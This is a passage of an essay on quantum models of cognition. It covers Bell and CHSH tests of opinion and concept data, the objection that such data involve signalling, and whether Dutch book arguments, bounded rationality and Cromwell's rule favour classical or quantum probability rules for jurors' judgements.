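Asking a question at different times does not rule out all classical models. Atmanspacher and Filk (2010) proposed a test in which people answer the same question at two out of three moments. If asking changes nothing, anyone whose answers at the first and third moments differ must have switched between the first and second or between the second and third. The share of people who switch over the long interval therefore cannot exceed the sum of the shares over the two short ones. In a quantum model, a juror whose state rotates by 30° in each short interval breaks this rule, because she switches with probability 1/4 over each short interval and 3/4 over the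 long one. A classical juror can also break it if answering changes her state, and Tull and Ozawa conclude that the test excludes only models in which asking changes nothing.

The physicist John Bell found in 1964 that the difficulty could be avoided by questioning two separate parts of a system at once, so that neither answer can disturb the other. Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt gave the test its usual form, the CHSH inequality, in 1969. Busemeyer and Bruza apply it to opinions, using hypothetical figures. Question A asks whether one country is in good shape, and X asks whether its president is doing a good job. B and Y ask the same about a second country and its president. Each respondent answers one question about a country and one about a president, so there are four pairs.

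| Pair | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | 0.271 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.469 | 0.481 |
| A and Y | 0.115 | 0.331 | 0.269 | 0.285 | −0.200 |
| B and X | 0.335 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.610 | 0.889 |
| B and Y | 0.296 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.543 | 0.678 |

The correlation is the share of people whose two answers agree minus the share whose answers differ. For A and X it is (0.271 + 0.469) − (0.175 + 0.084) = 0.481. The test adds three of the correlations and subtracts the fourth, here the one for A and Y:

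0.481 + 0.200 + 0.889 + 0.678 = 2.25

No classical table for all four questions can give more than 2. To see why, write +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and suppose that a respondent has an answer a, b, x and y to each question, whichever two the interviewer asks. Her contribution to the sum is

ax − ay + bx + by = a(x − y) + b(x + y).

If x and y are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, the second is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. So each respondent contributes 2 or −2, and the average over all respondents cannot exceed 2. The limit also holds if people answer at random, as long as the chance of each answer does not depend on the companion question.

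About 45 per cent of people say "yes" to A whether it is paired with X or Y, and the rates for the other three questions are just as steady. Yet no single sixteen-cell table for all four questions can produce the four separate tables. This is called contextuality, in which each set of questions has its own probabilities but no joint distribution covers them all.

A quantum model can reach 2.25 with an entangled state. The country questions have one plane and the president questions another, and the two planes combine into a space with four axes, one for each pair of answers. Two separate states (a, b) and (c, d) combine into (ac, ad, bc, bd), where the product of the outer components equals the product of the inner ones. A state that breaks this rule can't be built from two separate states and is called entangled. One example is (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2, in which two answers agree with a probability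 of cos² of the angle between their axes. Suppose the "yes" axes for A, X, B and Y are at 0°, 22.5°, 45° and 67.5° in their planes. Three of the pairs are then 22.5° apart and have a correlation of 0.707, while A and Y are 67.5° apart and have a correlation of −0.707. Adding the first three correlations and subtracting the last gives 2√2, or about 2.83, which is the highest value quantum theory allows and is known as the Tsirelson bound.

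Entanglement alone is not enough to exceed the limit. A must also be incompatible with B, and X with Y. In the four-axis version of the juror's table, her state is (√(3/8), √(1/8), √(1/8), √(3/8)). The product of the outer two amplitudes is 3/8 and that of the inner two is 1/8. Because these products differ, the state is entangled, yet a classical table reproduces her answers exactly.

### Four conditions for a convincing violation

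Classical models that answer the questions in turn could reproduce even a violation. Tull and Ozawa prove that such a model exists whenever the figures for each question are as steady as in the four tables. The hidden state only has to record which question came first. After a "yes" to A, the respondent says "yes" to Y with probability 0.115 / 0.446 = 0.26, and after a "yes" to B with probability 0.296 / 0.369 = 0.80. Physicists rule out this kind of influence by making the two measurements so far apart that no signal can pass between them in time, but there is no such guarantee for two judgements made by one person.

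Tull and Ozawa therefore set out four conditions, as a programme for future experiments.

- It is natural to treat the two judgements as made in parallel, by separate parts of the mind.
- The probability of an answer does not depend on which question accompanies it. This is known as no-signalling.
- The correlations break the CHSH inequality.
- They stay within the Tsirelson bound, so that a quantum model remains available.

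Correlations can meet the fourth condition even when no quantum model fits them. Suppose A always agrees with X, A never agrees with Y, B and X have a correlation of 0.7, and B and Y have a correlation of 0. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0 = 2.7, which is below 2.83. But Y is then always the opposite of X, in quantum theory as in ordinary logic, so B's correlation with Y would have to be −0.7 rather than 0.

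Tull and Ozawa suggest a possible experiment in which people watch a video and answer one question about the sound, either whether it was loud or whether it was far away, and one about the picture, either whether it was red or whether it was natural. No-signalling would require "loud" to be equally likely whichever question about the picture was asked with it. Tull and Ozawa expect this to be the hardest condition to meet, because the parts of a mind are so closely connected.

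### Combined concepts

Researchers have claimed for years that there is entanglement in the mind, mostly based on how people combine concepts. Some of this work makes a simpler point without a Bell test. Pisano and Sozzo (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, discuss data that the psychologist James Hampton collected in the 1980s. The proportion of people who counted a razor as a weapon was 0.63, as a tool 0.78, and as one of "weapons and tools" 0.83. This breaks the conjunction rule. Pisano and Sozzo attribute such results to a separate, "emergent" layer of reasoning with a quantum structure. A classical modeller can reply that "weapons and tools" is a separate category with its own variable. The razor result is also a problem for the projection model of the Linda problem, in which a conjunction can never seem more likely than its more likely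 part.

The Bell tests are more ambitious. Aerts and colleagues asked people to pick the best example of "two different wind directions" from each of two short lists. One list offered north and south or east and west, and the other offered north-east and south-west or south-east and north-west. The four correlations, calculated from the shares that Tull and Ozawa reproduce, give a sum of 2.48. Bruza and colleagues tested the ambiguous phrase "ring pen" by showing participants primes that favoured one sense of each word and recording whether each prime had worked. Their results give a sum of 2.60. Both sums lie between the classical and quantum limits, as proponents of mental entanglement would expect.

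Dzhafarov and Kujala objected in 2014 that Bell's argument does not apply to data of this kind, because how often people make one choice changes with the options in the other. When the other list offered north and south, 38 per cent of people chose north-east over south-west, compared with 55 per cent when it offered east and west. In the "ring pen" data, one of the primes for "pen" worked 24 per cent of the time with one prime for "ring" and 49 per cent with the other. No model of two separate judgements, classical or quantum, can produce such shifts, and that includes the entangled state proposed to explain the data.

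The objection seems to me decisive as a matter of arithmetic, too.

A classical model can exceed 2 if some people's answers depend on the companion question, and each 1 per cent of such people raises the limit by 0.02. In the wind data, the shares for the four lists shift by 9, 2, 17 and 6 percentage points when the companion list changes. These shifts total 34 points and raise the limit to 2.68, above the observed 2.48. For "ring pen" the shifts total 60 points and raise the limit to 3.2, above the observed 2.60. Ordinary influence of one choice on the other, no larger than these shifts indicate, is therefore enough to account for both results.

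According to Tull and Ozawa, Aerts and colleagues reply that steady shares are sufficient but not necessary to show the absence of signalling. They also place the entanglement in the act of choosing a pair, not only in the state of mind beforehand. This removes the conflict with the data, but it also removes the argument against classical models, because Bell's theorem assumes two separate acts. If the choice is a single act, a classical process can use both lists together and pick each pair as often as people do. Someone asked to find two winds that go well together has good reason to look at both lists before choosing.

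## Whether a rational person should follow the classical rules

A quantum model that fitted every experiment on jurors would describe how they judge, but it would not settle how they ought to. Pothos, Basieva and colleagues (2019) point out in *Perspectives on correctness in probabilistic inference from psychology* that physicists don't ask what a falling apple should do. A court, however, wants its jurors to reach the best verdicts, not just the typical ones.

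A judgement can also be correct by some set of rules without being rational. Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, imagine someone whose rule is to answer "yes" to every question. All her answers follow the rule, but the rule is silly. Similarly, the quantum rules allow people to judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, but that does not make the judgement rational unless the rules themselves are justified.

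Standards of correct reasoning have changed before. In Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A, many choose 2 and hardly anyone chooses 1. The correct choices in classical logic are A and 1, the only cards that could refute the rule. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater showed that A and 2 are usually the better choices for someone who wants to reduce uncertainty about the rule as much as possible. Their standard helps people reach a sensible goal, and a defence of the quantum rules would need to show that they do the same.

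### The Dutch book argument

The usual justification of the classical rules concerns betting. Suppose a person's probability for an event is the price, as a share of the prize, at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays the prize if the event occurs. A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses whatever happens. By the Dutch book theorem, associated with the statistician Bruno de Finetti, her prices expose her to a Dutch book if and only if they break the classical rules.

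Suppose a juror in the state S+ sets her prices by the quantum rules. A public record will later show whether the defendant committed the crime and whether the court punished him, and each ticket pays $100 if its description proves true. She values "punished" at $93.30, "guilty and punished" at $37.50 and "innocent and punished" at $12.50. A bookmaker sells her the "punished" ticket and buys the other two from her. She pays $93.30 and receives $50, so she is $43.30 down before any ticket pays out.

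| What the record shows | She collects | She pays out | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty and punished | $100 | $100 | −$43.30 |
| Innocent and punished | $100 | $100 | −$43.30 |
| Not punished | $0 | $0 | −$43.30 |

Her loss is the interference term, 0.433, multiplied by the prize. In the state S− the interference has the opposite sign, so the bookmaker makes the opposite trades and she loses the same amount.

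The argument assumes small stakes, because people who dislike risk or losses have other reasons for taking or refusing a bet. Jurors also seldom face such bets. But the sure loss reveals an inconsistency that exists even if nobody exploits it. Together, the two tickets she sold pay exactly what the "punished" ticket pays, so she has valued the same thing at both $93.30 and $50. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020), a paper on the foundations of physics, interprets the argument this way, saying that people who find a Dutch book against themselves can conclude that their beliefs conflict and revise them.

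### The defence of the quantum rules

In *The rational status of quantum cognition*, Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017) accept that a rational person avoids sure losses and argue that the quantum rules also pass this test. Their argument assumes that a question asked by itself is different from an identically worded question asked after an incompatible one, so a person may set a separate price for each.

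The proof checks the requirements of the Dutch book theorem one at a time. The Born rule meets the requirements for single events, and Lüders' rule has the same form as classical conditional probability when the order of questions is fixed. The juror's four probabilities with guilt asked first therefore form a classical table, as do her four with punishment asked first, so a bookmaker cannot exploit either table.

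The bookmaker also cannot exploit the difference between a direct question and a question that follows a verdict, as long as the tickets concern answers given in court. Suppose the $93.30 ticket applies only if the judge asks about punishment alone, and the other two apply only if he asks for a verdict first. The judge can do only one of these, and the bookmaker refunds any ticket that does not apply. The juror is not certain to lose in either case, because if the judge asks about punishment alone, she has paid $93.30 for a ticket that may pay $100, and if he asks for a verdict first, she has received $50 and may have to pay out $100.

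The proof is sound, but it applies to far more than the quantum rules. Someone who priced the direct question at $20 or $70 would be just as safe from a Dutch book, because no bet links the two proceedings. So would someone whose prices broke the QQ equality. Pothos and colleagues acknowledge that a classical reasoner with separate sample spaces reaches the same verdict on rationality. They prefer the quantum rules because these specify how the separate spaces are related, whereas a classical modeller usually adds the separation after seeing the data. That argument concerns which theory explains behaviour better. The Dutch book theorem is not a reason for anyone to relate the spaces in the quantum way, and Pothos and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "the heart of rationality is still classical probability theory".

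*Quantum probability, intuition, and human rationality*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Pothos and Busemeyer, objects that the quantum rules lack an intuitive foundation for reasoning about the everyday world. It argues that the classical rules come from avoiding contradictions, and that quantum logic permits them. The second claim is wrong about the logic of subspaces, which rules out contradictions but gives up the distributive law. The demand for a foundation is still fair, and the Dutch book theorem provides one only within each set of compatible questions.

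### Matters of fact

The defence of judgements that break the classical rules is harder to apply to guilt, because a man either committed the crime or did not, whatever the court asks the juror and in whatever order. The psychologist Steven Sloman put this objection to Pothos and colleagues about Linda, the supposed feminist bank teller. He argued that there is always the equivalent of a registry that shows who works in a bank. Pothos and colleagues concede that people who think Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller are consistent with their own representation of the questions, but that the representation is mistaken. The same goes for people who think a Scandinavian more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blue eyes. By this reasoning, the defence does not cover a juror's bets on guilt.

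Pothos and colleagues also tested whether people treat identically worded questions as different. More than 1,800 online participants estimated how many of 100 people fitting a description had some property. The typical estimate for "bank teller" was about 9 when it was judged by itself and about 11 when it was judged alongside "feminist" and the conjunction of the two (p = 0.043). Participants also read about Julie, a karate black belt waiting alone at a bus stop. The typical estimate of how many such women would be scared was about 15 when a companion question mentioned a lost kitten and 21 when it mentioned a car about to hit her. These effects are small, and they need not reflect a change in meaning, since a likely statement on the same screen may pull the other estimates upwards. Pothos and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

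They believe that some questions about the outside world do change with their context. Suppose a baby, Eve, sleeps on her front 90 per cent of the time, but wakes and rolls over whenever her parents check on her. If nobody checks at ten o'clock, the chance that she is on her back at eleven is 0.1. The chance that a check finds her on her front at ten and another finds her on her back at eleven may be much higher. In another example, a student hears his parents discuss whether Bubbles will have a heart attack. He thinks they mean his pet fish until a question about Bubbles going to the supermarket shows that they mean his grandfather.

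The conjunctions in these examples are reasonable, but so is the classical treatment, which counts Eve's position after a check and her position without one as two variables, and the fish and the grandfather as two individuals. Pothos and colleagues also include bets settled by a judge who shares the bettor's way of separating the questions. The bettor's protection then comes from how the judge settles the bets, and is little evidence that the beliefs are true.

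A juror's opinion on punishment is more like Eve's position than guilt. No registry records what she would have said, and asking her for a verdict may change her opinion. A prosecutor who bets on her answers should therefore set different prices for the two proceedings, and he can do so with classical probability tables.

### Limited minds

Even if the classical rules are the ideal, nobody can apply them to everything at once. Pothos, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information overload for (bounded) rational agents*, describe a voter who considers Brexit along with nine related yes-or-no questions, such as its effect on the economy. A single sample space for all ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, each with its own probability. They suggest that people divide their questions into groups, reason classically within each group, and treat questions in different groups as incompatible. With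 two groups of five, a 32-dimensional space is enough.

The voter must also know how the axes for one group relate to those for the other. A fully general rotation between two sets of 32 complex axes takes about 1,000 numbers to specify, so the saving disappears unless the relation is simple. Bayesian networks also reduce the number of values needed. If each of the ten questions depends directly on only two others, about 40 probabilities are enough, and they still define one classical table, so no Dutch book can be made against it. Pothos and colleagues calculated a marginal advantage for the quantum scheme over the networks, but acknowledged that it depended on how complex the relations between groups are.

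The division into groups also has a drawback. Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians with the same prior probabilities who know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. His result does not hold for people with different groupings, who may think they are discussing the same question when they are not. Two people with different Bayesian networks can have the same problem, so this drawback does not favour either shortcut.

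A shortcut's saving in memory explains why someone might use it, but whether she should depends on its accuracy, which the number of dimensions does not measure. People can also follow the classical rules in small problems. Agnoli and Krantz found in 1989 that brief training in the algebra of sets made the conjunction fallacy less common, and other researchers have trained people to use two-by-two tables like the juror's. If a juror can avoid an error with a pencil and a short lesson, her limited memory does little to justify the error.

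### A juror certain of innocence

The strongest intuitive case against the classical rules concerns certainty. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(guilty | evidence) = Pr(evidence | guilty) × Pr(guilty) / Pr(evidence).

If Pr(guilty) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever the evidence. Even a signed confession cannot change the mind of a juror who begins certain of innocence, and no evidence can change the mind of one who begins certain of guilt. Statisticians therefore advise against giving probability 0 or 1 to anything that could conceivably be otherwise. They call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland "to think it possible that you may be mistaken".

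A quantum juror can escape. Suppose she is in the state I, certain to answer "innocent", and the judge asks about punishment.

1. With probability 1/4 she answers "punish" and moves to P, from which she answers "guilty" with probability 3/4. This route contributes 0.1875.
2. With probability 3/4 she answers "do not punish" and moves to N, from which she answers "guilty" with probability 1/4. This route also contributes 0.1875.

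Altogether she has a 0.375 chance of answering "guilty", so 300 of 800 jurors who were certain of the man's innocence would now convict him.

Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero priors (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, tested whether people revise judgements they had held with certainty. Students in California, 57 in one experiment and 58 in the other, read about the theft of a woman's jewellery and divided 100 percentage points among the suspects. The story made her eleven-year-old son, Chad, and her husband, John, seem almost beyond suspicion, and about three quarters of participants gave each of them exactly 0.

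Half the participants then learned of a motive and rated the suspects again. In the first experiment, Chad had crashed a car and needed money for the repairs. In the second, John had secret gambling debts. The other half read the same information as an unproven claim, rated its probability, and rated it again after learning that Chad or John was the thief. Bayes' rule requires the probability of guilt and the probability of the motive to rise by the same factor.

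| Average rating | Chad | John |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect is the thief, before the motive | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Suspect is the thief, given the motive | 34% | 39% |
| Claim about the motive is true | 40% | 41% |
| Claim is true, given that the suspect is the thief | 79% | 83% |

Participants' average estimate of the probability that Chad was the thief rose by a factor of about 23, but their average estimate for the claim only doubled. On these averages, Bayes' rule would have raised the estimate for Chad to about 3 per cent. The mismatch was highly significant in both experiments, and about a fifth of participants raised their estimate for Chad from zero or nearly zero to more than 50 per cent.

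The participants' change of mind seems sensible, and it may not break Bayes' rule. They rated the claim at 40 per cent after reading a detailed version of it in a crime story, where an allegation is itself a clue. Bayes' rule requires the probability they would have given the claim before anyone raised it, and few people would expect an eleven-year-old to have crashed a car. If that probability was about 3.5 per cent, the rise from 1.5 to 34 per cent is exactly what the rule gives. Basieva and colleagues grant that some of the zeros may stand for very small numbers, though they doubt that people have such a fine scale. They also suggest that adding up the claim's probability over all the suspects might reduce the violation.

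Basieva and colleagues' quantum model gives each suspect an axis and represents new information by a projector. For example, a detective who suspects only the first two of three people has a state in the plane of their axes. If the evidence is represented by the line midway between the second and third axes, accepting it gives the third suspect a probability of 1/2. Basieva and colleagues chose a line that reproduced the average ratings after the motive was revealed. The good fit is no evidence for the model because, as they acknowledge, the quantum rules allow most changes from one set of probabilities to another.

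The model is worse advice than Cromwell's rule. After projection onto a line, the third suspect has probability 1/2 however strongly the earlier evidence pointed to someone else, so the detective has forgotten everything else she knew. The juror in the state I received no evidence, because the judge only asked her opinion on punishment. The same question would lead 300 of 800 jurors who were certain of guilt to answer "innocent".

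Her instability also exposes her to a sure loss. While she is certain of innocence, she will give a bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if the man is guilty, since she thinks it worthless. After the judge has asked about punishment, she values the same ticket at $75 if she answered "punish" and at $25 if she answered "do not punish", and the bookmaker sells it back to her at that price. She loses at least $25 whichever answer she gives and whether or not the man did it. Calling guilt a different question after the punishment question does not prevent the loss, because the same record settles the ticket. Being open to strong evidence is a virtue, but a Bayesian can have it by starting at 0.001 instead of 0, without the error of letting an unrelated question change her verdict.

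### QBism

Some physicists also connect quantum probability with rational belief, but their claim is different. In QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that grew out of Bayesian ideas, the probabilities physicists calculate for atoms and electrons are the degrees of belief of whoever uses the theory. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* argues that a physicist who believes a system to be quantum must assign probabilities by the Born rule or be open to a Dutch book.

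This argument keeps the classical rule against accepting sets of bets that guarantee a loss, and adds a belief about a particular kind of physical system. It does not imply that the physicist's own mind follows quantum rules, or that she should use them to judge questions about bank tellers and burglaries. A juror is also judging an ordinary fact, so the QBist physicist is more like the prosecutor who predicts the juror's answers. If the experiments convinced him that jurors obey the quantum model, he would be right to use the Born rule for those answers.
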